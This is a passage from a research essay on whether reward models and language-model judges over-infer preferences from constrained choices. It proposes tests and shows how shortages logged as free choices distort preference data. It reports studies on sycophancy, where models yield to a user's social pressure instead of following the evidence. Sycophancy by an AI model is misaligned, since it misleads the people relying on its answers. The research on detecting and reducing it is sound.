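Each $k$ is the model's internal summary of a reply and its prompt, $v$ is a direction associated with high reward, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each past choice therefore raises the scores of replies that resemble the chosen one and lowers those of replies that resemble the rejected one. With this method, 77.81 per cent of correct predictions changed when the labels were swapped, and accuracy on new examples in the same dataset rose to about 75 per cent.

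This improvement could do harm when choices are constrained, because the update has no term for how freely the user chose. A stated constraint could change the summaries $k$, but the step would still favour whatever the user picked. Suppose Mara's history recorded decaf as a win over a regular coffee that had sold out. A model that followed her choices closely would be misled more than one that barely responded to which option she chose.

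### Remembered facts and real users

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses real users instead of simulated ones. In it, 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both replies, but it had access to facts about the person for only one of them. When the model had an ordinary instruction to use relevant memories, people preferred the reply with memory 38.7 per cent of the time and the reply without it 41.9 per cent of the time. They had no preference the rest of the time.

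On 291 pairs where people had a clear preference, Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, picked the reply with memory 81.1 per cent of the time when its input included the memories. People picked it 45.0 per cent of the time. When the memories were left out of its input, Skywork usually picked the other reply. It was highly sensitive to the prompt, but its choices matched people's only 52.9 per cent of the time with the memories and 58.8 per cent without them.

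The study's own model scores 12 features of each pair and combines them in a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a choice between two options. It predicted 72.8 per cent of the clear preferences. More headings and greater length were the strongest predictors that someone would prefer the reply with memory. Another feature measures whether the remembered facts justify the reply's assumptions about the user, which is close to the question about Mara's receipts. But a language model supplies that score, and if it wrongly rates "prefers decaf" as justified by ten kiosk purchases, the regression will include that error.

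Ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 per cent. For preferences that had been strong the first time, the figure was 74 per cent. A model's accuracy can exceed this repeat agreement, so the study's model still has room to improve, even though the study describes its accuracy as approaching this level. If people depart at random from their settled preference in one judgement out of five, two judgements will agree 68 per cent of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), but a model that always predicted the settled preference would match 80 per cent of judgements. The same calculation for strong preferences gives about 85 per cent.

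### Separating pressure from evidence

A single score can also hide why a reply did well. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. They argue that ordinary reward models do not distinguish giving in to social pressure from ignoring the evidence in the prompt. A language model that did neither would give the same answer whether or not a self-described expert insisted on a particular answer, but would change its answer if the evidence pointed the other way.

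They built 800 groups of prompts. Each group combines one question with two opposing sets of evidence and three strengths of pressure. Instead of learning a reward from preferences, they wrote one with five terms:

- resistance to pressure
- agreement with the evidence
- taking the position the evidence supports when it contradicts the user
- a penalty for vague or automatic agreement
- factual correctness, for mathematics and physics only

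A separate model checks whether each reply agrees with or contradicts the answer given to the same evidence without pressure. The training method, GRPO, scores several replies to one prompt and subtracts the average score from each, so a term that depends only on the prompt cancels here too.

All the models with published scores improved. On questions of opinion, the shift in Mistral-7B's answers between weak and strong pressure fell from 0.081 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores come from the same contradiction detector that supplied the reward, so an outside benchmark is better evidence. On a benchmark with forms of pressure that the training prompts didn't contain, training reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 percentage points.

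This work puts pressure on the model that answers, whereas an order or a short menu limits the person whose choice the model has to interpret. That difference determines which part of the reward would be useful. When a model judges Mara's choice, the kiosk's menu is evidence and should change the answer. If developers treated the menu as pressure and rewarded the model for giving the same answer with or without it, they would train the model not to discount her choice at all.

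### Insensitivity or correspondence bias?

A reward model that ignores most of the prompt will favour the same reply whether Mara chose decaf freely or had no alternative. The model may simply score replies that act above replies that ask questions, without inferring anything about her, but the result looks like extreme correspondence bias. Removing her purchases from the prompt would help show which fault the model has. The table gives invented score differences between ordering decaf and asking first. Positive numbers favour ordering.

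| Reward model | No purchases mentioned | Chose decaf from a full menu | Bought decaf, nothing else on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts correctly | −1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Ignores the prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shows correspondence bias | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The biased model uses the purchases but ignores the menu. Better training on prompts might fix a model that ignores the prompt, but that model could then produce the biased model's scores if it learned to use purchases before menus. Skywork's tendency to favour personal replies suggests that a reward model could produce the biased row by favouring any reply that repeats a remembered fact, without inferring anyone's tastes. A test would therefore need to control for repetition as well.

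None of these studies of reward models compares the scores given after a free choice with those given after the same choice made under a constraint. They show that reward models can make too little use of a prompt, misread a history or rely too much on remembered facts, and any of these errors could distort such a comparison.

The closest experiment varies a constraint but tests assistants instead of reward models. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which a user's preference stays the same but should guide the answer in only one of them. In one pair, a user who will drink only single-origin pour-over coffee wants advice on what to buy at a market counter. In the second situation, the user has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. When Claude Opus 5 chose from four prepared replies, it correctly switched to the urn coffee. When it wrote its own reply,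 it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

When the eight assistants tested wrote their own replies, they applied the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of pairs and handled both situations correctly in 4 to 18 per cent. When they picked from prepared replies, they handled both correctly in 24 to 66 per cent of pairs, although the two tasks use different scoring rules. A reward model also judges existing replies, so its task is more like picking from prepared replies, where the assistants did better. But the prompts in PairPref state the user's preference outright, and the limited credit affects only what the user should do next. A reward model reading Mara's receipts would first have to work out whether buying the only coffee on sale revealed a preference.

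## How could the bias be tested in reward models and language model judges?

A direct test would show an evaluator the same essay twice, saying once that the writer chose which side to argue and once that the side was assigned, and compare what the evaluator concludes about the writer. The protocol below is a proposal, and all the figures in its examples are invented. It adapts the Castro experiments by having a language model judge answer questions about the writer and a reward model score statements about them.

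### Topics, essays and assignments

The topics should be new, because models have learned the classic materials of psychology. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o matched all 44 items of a personality questionnaire to the traits they measure and scored every answer option correctly. A model that recognises the Castro study might follow the textbook and infer nothing from an assigned essay.

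Recognising a study may matter less than this suggests. When *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) paraphrased or anonymised two classic studies, the models' success at simulating the participants changed by at most 5.2 percentage points. In another classic study, two models usually named the experiment but failed to reproduce its results. But because the rewritten studies kept the structure of the originals, a model could still have recognised the type of task, so using new topics is still an easy precaution.

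One suitable topic is whether a town should replace its bus routes with vans that passengers book by phone. Each topic needs an essay for and an essay against, and the two should be equally strong, because a stronger essay is better evidence of the writer's view. Strength can be measured with the method in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), in which two language models score each text from −4 (strongly backing one side) to +4 (strongly backing the other) without knowing which model or condition produced it, and their scores are averaged. The raters should be different models from the evaluators being tested.

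Each essay then appears word for word in every condition, and only the explanation of why the writer argued that side changes. The table gives the correct answers for an essay in favour of the vans at a school where 1,000 students support the plan and 1,000 oppose it. When an instructor assigns sides by coin toss, half of each group has to argue for the vans. In the other two conditions, the instructor knows the students' opinions, and assigns 80 per cent of them to their own side in one condition and to the opposite side in the other.

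| How the writer came to argue for the vans | Essays by supporters | Essays by opponents | Chance that the writer is a supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Coin toss, mild request | 490 | 200 | 71% |
| Coin toss, grade at stake | 500 | 300 | 63% |
| Coin toss, threat of expulsion | 500 | 475 | 51% |
| Grade at stake, side usually fits the student's opinion | 800 | 120 | 87% |
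| Grade at stake, side usually opposes it | 200 | 480 | 29% |

These figures assume that 40 per cent of opponents comply with a mild request, 60 per cent when a grade is at stake and 95 per cent under threat of expulsion. Nearly all supporters comply in every case. A full design would combine each strength of pressure with each way of assigning sides, but these six conditions are enough to distinguish between the main explanations.

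The last row is the hardest to pass by accident. An evaluator that moves its estimate part of the way back to 50 per cent for every assignment would do reasonably well on the coin tosses. It would fail the last row, because there an essay in favour is evidence that the writer opposes the plan.

Some prompts should also describe a student who refuses to write. Under the mild request, 10 supporters and 300 opponents refuse to argue for the vans, so only 3 per cent of those who refuse are supporters. An evaluator that ignores everything people do under pressure would still estimate a 50 per cent chance that the student is a supporter.

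### Questions for a judge

The judge rates the writer's attitude on a scale, for comparison with the human experiments, and gives the probability that the writer supports the plan, for comparison with Bayes' rule. Half of the prompts state how many students support the plan and how many in each group comply. The other half describe the pressure only in words, so researchers ask the judge to estimate those numbers and then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability they imply.

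Vitali and Banaji (2026) compared stated and implied answers in this way in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and estimated who was the doctor. They then read that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. Both models' revised answers came close to what Bayes' rule implied.

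The experiment also exposed two problems. All 210 of Claude's revised answers were 100 per cent when it estimated the rates of surgery first, but the median was 95 per cent when it estimated them last. Asking for the quantities used in Bayes' rule can therefore change the answer, so researchers should ask each question in a separate conversation. The second problem is that in at least 99 per cent of trials the models gave zero as the share of nurses who perform surgery, which makes any revised answer below 100 per cent inconsistent with that estimate. Researchers can make estimates of zero less likely by using constraints that some people plainly resist and asking for numbers out of 1,000.

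The test is stricter when it spans separate conversations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) distinguish between probabilities that are consistent within one chat and probabilities that are consistent across several. They found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule without step-by-step reasoning, but follow it far better when they can reason and run code. Researchers should therefore test a judge with the same settings developers use when it labels data.

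This finding also points to a weakness in the prompts that state compliance rates. They look like probability exercises, so a reasoning model may solve them correctly but still infer too much from an ordinary story. The prompts without figures are a better guide to how the judge behaves when nobody sets up the calculation for it.

The comparison between stated and implied answers should also measure how far apart they are. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures a model's beliefs by the probabilities it assigns to different continuations of a text, then correlates the changes in belief that Bayes' rule predicts with the changes that occur. A model whose beliefs always moved twice as far as the rule predicts would still have a perfect correlation, so correlation alone would miss the error.

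The wording of the question matters too. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes a test in which GPT-4 failed when researchers asked whether a character knew something but succeeded when they asked which possibility was more likely. In the first case, it had not committed to an answer without near certainty. A judge that declines to say what a writer believes may likewise be cautious rather than unbiased, which is a reason to ask it for a probability.

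Researchers also should not ask the judge whether someone else's conclusion about the writer is fair, because a judge's evaluation of an inference can differ from the inference it makes itself. The models in Vitali and Banaji's study condemned a person who gave the same kind of statistical answer that the models had given.

### Statements for a reward model

A reward model receives a prompt that contains the story, the essay and a question about the writer's view. It then scores two replies: "The writer supports the plan" and "The writer opposes the plan". The replies are equally long and differ in one word. Let $D$ be the difference between their scores:

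$$D = r(x,\text{supports}) - r(x,\text{opposes})$$

As with the coffee replies, a single score would be misleading because the prompt can raise or lower both scores. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that a Skywork reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in six reward models' scores, while human ratings of the same responses showed almost no variation between prompts. If the score for "supports" falls when the prompt mentions an assignment, the change in prompt alone may be responsible.

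Taking the difference between two replies to the same prompt removes that problem, but a reward model may still favour the word "supports", or the idea of vans, before it receives any essay. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that reward models tended to favour words with positive associations when the prompt asked for the "best" or "greatest" thing, and words with negative associations when it asked for the "worst". Preferences also vary with the underlying language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared Llama and Gemma models on a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and found "Freedom" at the Llama end of the ranking and "Love" at the Gemma end.

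Comparing the two essays removes any such preference that stays constant:

$$G = D_{\text{essay for}} - D_{\text{essay against}}$$

The retained share is $G$ under assignment divided by $G$ under free choice. Researchers should also run each prompt with the wording reversed, so that supporting the buses means opposing the vans.

Judging whether the retained share is too large requires a benchmark on the same scale. After the constant preference for one reply is subtracted, a score difference may be proportional to the log-odds that the writer supports the plan. If so, the unknown multiplier cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the retained share. The right benchmark is then the retained share that Bayes' rule gives in log-odds rather than probabilities.

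Researchers can check this assumption with prompts that contain no essay but say that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the students support the plan. These percentages have log-odds of −1.39, 0 and 1.39, so $D$ should rise in two equal steps. If it doesn't, researchers can still use the retained share to tell whether a stronger constraint narrows the gap, but not whether it narrows the gap enough.

### A worked example

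Suppose that the instructor tosses a coin, a grade is at stake and the prompt states the compliance rates. The chance that the writer supports the vans is 62.5 per cent after an essay in favour and 37.5 per cent after an essay against. Under free choice, the figures are 90 and 10 per cent. In percentage points, the correct retained share is 25 divided by 80, or 0.31. In log-odds it is

$$\frac{\ln\frac{62.5}{37.5}-\ln\frac{37.5}{62.5}}{\ln\frac{90}{10}-\ln\frac{10}{90}} = \frac{1.02}{4.39} \approx 0.23$$

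A judge answers 88 and 12 per cent under free choice, and 75 and 25 per cent under assignment. Its retained share is 0.66 in percentage points and 0.55 in log-odds, about twice the correct figure in either case. A reward model gives the following scores:

| Prompt | "Supports" | "Opposes" | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, essay for | 2.9 | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| Free choice, essay against | 0.2 | 2.6 | −2.4 |
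| Assigned, essay for | 1.5 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Assigned, essay against | 0.3 | 1.3 | −1.0 |

The gap $G$ is 6.0 under free choice and 3.2 under assignment, so the retained share is 0.53. An unbiased model with the same free-choice gap would have a gap of about 1.4 under assignment. The two values of $D$ average 0.6 in each condition, which is this model's constant preference for "supports". Using only the essay in favour would give a retained share of 2.2 divided by 3.6, or 0.61.

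Now suppose that the judge receives no figures and again answers 75 per cent after the assigned essay in favour. In separate conversations, it estimates that half of the students support the plan, and that 950 out of 1,000 supporters and 350 out of 1,000 opponents would comply. Those estimates imply an answer of 73 per cent, so the judge's answer is close to what its own estimates support. If 600 out of 1,000 opponents would really comply, the judge has underestimated the pressure. A judge that estimated 600 and still answered 75 per cent would have estimated the pressure correctly but failed to account for it in its answer.

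### Prices, empty shelves and orders

Essays are very different from most preference data, so the test should include everyday choices. In one set of stories, Mara buys decaf from a kiosk that sells decaf and regular coffee at the same price. In the constrained versions, regular coffee has sold out, or it costs four times as much, or Mara's manager has told her to bring decaf to a meeting. Matching stories swap the two drinks. The judge estimates the chance that Mara prefers decaf to regular. For the reward model, the test compares the score of a statement that she prefers decaf with the score of a statement that she prefers regular.

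Prices need particular care. Lin cites research showing that a model told a product costs $8 instead of $5 may also assume that competitors' prices and the wider economy have changed. Expensive regular coffee could similarly suggest a shortage or a kiosk whose customers have unusual tastes. The story should give a local reason for the price, such as a pricing error that morning, and say that other cafés charge normal prices.

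A program can produce many such stories from templates. Malberg and colleagues used pairs of templates with gaps, and their program filled any gap that appeared in both templates with the same words, which keeps accidental differences out of the comparison. They checked 300 of their tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic, so someone should read every story before it goes into the experiment.

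### Ruling out other explanations

Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, separated this effect from the effect of the added text's content. They measured other biases in eight models with no earlier user message, with a neutral message and with a message that expressed a bias. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the bias was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 with a neutral one and 0.401 with a biased one. The biased content therefore reduced the bias relative to a neutral message, but without the neutral message for comparison, it would have appeared to increase it.

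The essay test needs a similar comparison. One version leaves out how the writer came to argue a side, another adds a neutral sentence about the essay's deadline, and the others replace that sentence with one of equal length stating that the writer chose the side freely or was assigned it. If the deadline sentence narrows the gap as much as the assignment sentence does, the evaluator isn't responding to the constraint itself.

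A reward model may also match the reply to the essay without inferring anything about the writer. To detect this, in some prompts the writer copies out someone else's essay, chosen by coin toss, for typing practice. The copied text is no evidence of the writer's opinion, so any remaining gap is an error. If it is as wide as the gap for an assigned essay, matching alone can explain both. Another check replaces the essay with one on an unrelated topic, following Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who scored responses under unrelated prompts, prompts of matched length and paraphrases. With the unrelated essay, $D$ should return to its value with no essay.

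To check comprehension, researchers can ask the judge who chose the side and how freely the writer could decide. They should ask this after the judge has estimated the writer's attitude, because similar questions reduced the bias in Toyama's participants when they came first. For a reward model, researchers can compare its scores for "The instructor chose the writer's side" and "The writer chose the side".

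The evaluator's own opinion may also influence its judgment, as some of the Castro readers seem to have relied on theirs. *Advising or Convincing?* establishes each model's opinion by making it choose between the two sides several times, then measures how far its other answers favor that side. The same procedure would show whether a judge that likes the vans is more likely to infer that someone else supports them.

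The tests should also vary wording and layout. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes a study in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Each story should therefore appear in several paraphrases, with the answer options in both orders and under different labels. Versions in other languages should name the same country and describe equally strong pressure.

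When a model's answer probabilities are available, researchers can also measure how much the sentence about the assignment contributes to an answer's probability. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) does this for a number that might bias an estimate. It averages the change in an answer's log-probability when the number is added to each combination of the other parts of the prompt (eight combinations if there are three other parts). A contribution near zero would suggest that the model ignores the assignment, but even a larger one could be less than the assignment warrants.

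Agreement with people on a related question can't replace any of these checks. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models rate a physician who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it, and compared the models' ratings with people's ratings from a published dataset. Both people and models rated the physician's character higher when the physician reported the fraud. Reporting also raised the models' ratings of the physician's wish to help others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, but didn't change people's ratings of it. A judge could similarly agree with people about a writer's character but not about the writer's attitude.

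### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how a judge might answer under each explanation after reading an essay in favour of the vans. The prompts state the compliance rates. The three assigned conditions are the coin toss with a grade at stake, the coin toss with a threat of expulsion, and the instructor who usually has students argue against their own opinion.

| Explanation | Free choice | Grade at stake | Threat | Side usually opposes opinion | Knows who chose the side |
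|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational inference | 90% | 63% | 51% | 29% | Yes |
| Overattribution | 90% | 75% | 68% | 55% | Yes |
| Prompt insensitivity | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | No |
| Failed comprehension | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | No |
| Overcorrection | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |

Only overattribution would count as correspondence bias. In failed comprehension, the judge uses the essay but misses that the writer was assigned a position, so a clearer prompt might solve the problem. The judge that is insensitive to the prompt is the only one in the table whose answer stays the same when the essay argues against the vans.

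Overcorrection could look like success in the threat case, because a judge that answers 50 per cent whenever it detects an assignment would be almost exactly right. The cases of the mild request and the student who refused would both reveal the error. For the mild request, the correct answer is 71 per cent.

An average can also hide a mixture of different responses. If a judge misses the assignment in half of the stories and answers 90 per cent, but disregards the essay in the other half and answers 50 per cent, its average is 70 per cent, which resembles partial discounting. The wide spread of answers about the assigned pro-Castro essay raised the same possibility. Researchers should therefore compare the answers to individual stories with the comprehension checks.

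When a prompt gives no figures, a rational judge would answer from its own estimates, which may be far from the percentages in the table. A judge that estimates that most opponents will refuse could therefore give the answers in the overattribution row while reasoning correctly.

### Repeated answers and new stories

A judge can answer the same question differently each time, so one answer per prompt isn't enough. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) turns eight classic experiments into reusable tests of four biases, not including correspondence bias. It uses the probability of each answer option for open models, and the frequency of each answer over repeated queries for closed ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored two closed judges by averaging ten single-digit ratings, and still found ties in 27 and 36 per cent of comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A probability from 0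 to 100 should distinguish conditions more finely.

More repeats give a better estimate of what the judge thinks about one story, but say little about other stories. Suppose that researchers collect $k$ answers on each of $m$ topics, and that a share $\rho$ of the variation in the answers is due to differences between topics. The number of independent answers that would be equally informative is

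$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With 40 topics, 100 answers on each and $\rho$ equal to 0.3, the 4,000 answers carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Doubling the answers per topic raises this only to 132, while doubling the topics raises it to 261.

The analysis must account for this grouping. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of illusions about time, built 6,684 pairs of scenarios from 115 templates and calculated its margins of error by template, because stories from the same template aren't independent. For the proposed test, researchers could draw whole topics at random with replacement and recalculate the retained share for each sample to see how much it varies. To compare several evaluators on the same stories, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends a single statistical model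 that allows for differences between questions and between groups of questions.

Running extra prompts costs little, so researchers can easily try many versions and report the most striking. Lin therefore recommends registering the main comparison in advance, along with a rule for when to stop collecting data, such as once the margin of error is small enough. Researchers should also decide beforehand how close to the benchmark counts as unbiased, because a result that isn't significantly different from the benchmark may only mean that there were too few topics to detect a difference. Wu and Dreher set such a limit, 0.20 points on their scale, before concluding that two sets of model ratings were equivalent.

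To find out whether evaluators make the same error as people, researchers would have to give the same stories to human readers. The benchmark can show that a judge infers too much, but not whether it infers more than a person would.

### Essays by people whose views are known

Invented compliance rates give every story a correct answer, but they don't measure how often real people comply. To measure that, researchers could recruit students, record their opinions privately, then toss a coin to decide which side each student has to argue, and record who refuses. Another group would freely choose which side to argue.

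Suppose that 50 supporters and 50 opponents of the vans are told to argue in favour, and that all of the supporters and 45 of the opponents do so. Supporters then wrote 50 of the 95 essays, or 53 per cent. If a judge reads all 95 and its estimates of the chance that the writer is a supporter average 75 per cent, it infers too much from the essays, whatever it believes about compliance. Comparing its estimates with the actual share would show whether a conclusion that follows from the judge's beliefs is also true, which the estimates alone can't show.

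Real essays may also contain clues that invented ones lack, such as a grudging tone or a weak final paragraph. A judge that can use these clues should give higher estimates for the supporters' essays than for the opponents', but its estimates across all 95 essays should still average about 53 per cent.

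## What would the bias do to preference data?

A judge that infers too much from one assigned essay misjudges one writer, but the same error in training data can affect everyone who uses the resulting model. Records that present forced choices as free ones can introduce this error even without a biased judge.

### Forced choices logged as free ones

Suppose a shop sells two products, A and B, with true scores of 1 and 0. Customers who can buy either one choose A 73 per cent of the time. Sometimes A has sold out, so the customer buys B, and the log enters this as a win for B over A. If A is missing in a share $m$ of the records, its share of the recorded wins is

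$$P(A \text{ wins}) = (1-m)\times 0.731$$

| Records in which A was missing | A's share of recorded wins | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.65 |
| 20% | 58% | 0.34 |
| 31.6% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 40% | 44% | −0.25 |
| 50% | 37% | −0.55 |

Once A is missing from more than about 32 per cent of the records, the learner ranks B above A. Collecting more records then makes the wrong ranking more likely. If A is missing from 40 per cent of them, its chance of ranking above B is about one in ten after 100 records and less than one in 10,000 after 1,000. A developer who checked whether the estimate had settled would become more confident in the wrong ranking.

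For a true gap of $\Delta$, the ranking reverses when $m$ exceeds $(1-e^{-\Delta})/2$. A weak preference, with a gap of 0.2, reverses when A is missing in just over 9 per cent of records. If A is missing in more than half, the ranking reverses however strong the preference is.

Mara chose regular coffee on 15 of her 20 holiday mornings and decaf on the other five. If the log counts each of her kiosk purchases as a win for decaf over regular, the two are tied after ten purchases, and the eleventh, just over two working weeks in, makes decaf her apparent favourite.

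Shortages that affect both products equally do less damage. If A and B are each missing in a fifth of the records, the learned gap shrinks from 1.00 to 0.57 but keeps its sign. But real shortages may be less even, since a shop is more likely to run out of the product people prefer.

### When the learner assumes the wrong menu

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studied this problem in robots that learn from people's choices. In its example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

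They sort such errors by two features. The first is whether the best option was actually available to the person or only in the set of options the robot assumed. The second is whether that assumed set left out available options, included unavailable ones, or did both.

They measured the effects by simulating a person who demonstrates a route across a grid containing lava. A simulated robot infers from the route how much the person minds lava and delay, then plans its own route. Regret is how much worse the robot's route is, by the person's true standards, because the robot assumed the wrong menu. The table gives averages over 24 cases of each kind.

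| Class | Where the best option was | Assumed menu, compared with the real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | On both menus | Too short | 0.04 |
| A2 | On both menus | Too long | −0.04 |
| A3 | On both menus | Some options missing, others added | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only on the assumed menu | Too long | 0.228 |
| B3 | Only on the assumed menu | Some options missing, others added | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so assuming the wrong menu often made the robot's route no worse. The average for B3 is high because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In one B3 example, the person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, and inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava.

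The results for A1 and A2 are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose a person would pick the same option from either of two menus. If the robot assumes the first menu when the second is real, it loses exactly as much as it would gain with the menus swapped. When both cases are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. A wrong assumption can help when it strengthens a true belief. For example, a robot that wrongly assumes a decaf lover could have bought regular coffee becomes more confident that the person prefers decaf.

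That theorem offers little reassurance about preference data. When logs omit shortages, the assumed menu is too long far more often than too short, so there is no reason to expect the two errors to balance. The theorem also doesn't cover people like Mara, who would have picked something else from the longer menu.

Mara's case can even fall into the worst class. Her real options were decaf and nothing, but the log entry "decaf beat regular" records them as decaf and regular. She prefers regular, so the entry reverses her preference. If the assumed menu also includes buying nothing, the case moves to B2. The learner then correctly infers that she prefers decaf to nothing, but it is still wrong about regular.

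Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger menu when in doubt, which makes B3 less likely. In Mara's case, this helps only by adding the option of buying nothing. But in their experiment with a natural human bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and a robot that assumed a wider choice of routes had a regret of 0.666. So even a full list of what was on the shelf can mislead if the customer never noticed some of it.

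An assumed menu that is too long is also harder to detect than one that is too short. If the menu is too short, someone may eventually choose an option that isn't on it, which reveals the error. If a learner wrongly assumes that the kiosk sells regular coffee, no purchase will ever contradict that assumption.

### Inferring the missing option

Some methods try to work out the constraint from behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts with a known reward and predicts how someone would act without constraints. It then looks for the constraint that rules out as much as possible of the behaviour that was predicted but not seen, without ruling out anything the person did. In one test, Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used later walks to detect an obstacle.

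Mara's holiday mornings could serve as the empty space. She chose decaf on a quarter of them, so if the kiosk sold both drinks, the probability of her buying decaf ten times in a row would be about one in a million. If the kiosk sold only decaf, ten in a row would be unsurprising. After seeing ten in a row, we would conclude by this method that the kiosk didn't sell regular coffee.

This method works only if Mara's tastes stay the same. If she gave up caffeine after her holiday, the method would attribute her new preference to a shortage, which is the reverse of correspondence bias. It also requires every observation to satisfy the constraint, so a single mistaken entry for a regular coffee would lead to the wrong answer.

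Without the holiday mornings, the method has nothing to start from, because either her taste or the menu could explain ten decafs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour, which is why methods of this kind generally take the reward as known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the same difficulty as a basic problem for both economics and inverse reinforcement learning, because many rewards can make the same choices look rational.

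### Small errors in the assumed behaviour

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines mathematically whether an almost correct account of people's circumstances would give an almost correct account of their preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a series of actions, using an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. Skalse and Abate analyze how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when that assumption is wrong. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank every possible way of behaving identically and 1 if they are exact opposites.

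Misjudging how randomly people choose is harmless, because the learner gets the size of the score gaps wrong but keeps the ranking. But if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

A tiny error in discounting can matter. Suppose a reward includes a bonus of 99 for entering a room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. Someone who values the next step at 99 per cent of the present one gains 99 and loses 99, so the room makes no difference to their behaviour. At 98 per cent, the loss is only 98 and the room is worth 1. Multiplying the bonus and the penalty by a thousand makes the room worth 1,000 at 98 per cent but still nothing at 99 per cent, so the first person's behaviour doesn't reveal the change.

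A one-off coffee purchase involves little discounting, but the result about actions applies more directly. A learner that predicts that ordering regular at the kiosk would produce a regular coffee is wrong about the action's outcome.

These worst-case results show that the error is large for some reward, not that it is usually large, so they are compatible with the median regret of zero in the lava experiment. The measure also ignores how strong a preference is. Mistaking someone who chooses A 51 per cent of the time for someone who chooses it 49 per cent of the time can count as a complete reversal, though the mistake would rarely matter in a café. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the rewards a learner considers might avoid some of these failures, as long as the true reward is still included.

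### Annotators who have to pick a winner

Annotators who compare replies face a different constraint. Both replies are on the screen, but many datasets provide no way to say that they are equally good. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyse the consequences with a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta\, e^{r_B}}$$

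The number $\theta$ controls how readily people see a tie. At 1, they never do, and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators who have to break a tie do so at random. The learned gap $\hat\Delta$ is then related to the true gap $\Delta$ by

$$\hat\Delta=\Delta+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

The added term shrinks the gap towards zero but never changes the gap's sign. The term's size is at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, or 0.96 when $\theta$ is 5. The table applies the model to a true gap of 1 in favour of A. The last column gives every tie to B instead of breaking ties at random.

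| $\theta$ | Pairs that annotators see as tied | Learned gap, ties broken at random | Learned gap, all ties given to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.36 | −1.30 |

Forced choices between equally good options are fairly harmless if annotators choose more or less at random, but they can reverse a ranking if something biases all the annotators in the same direction.

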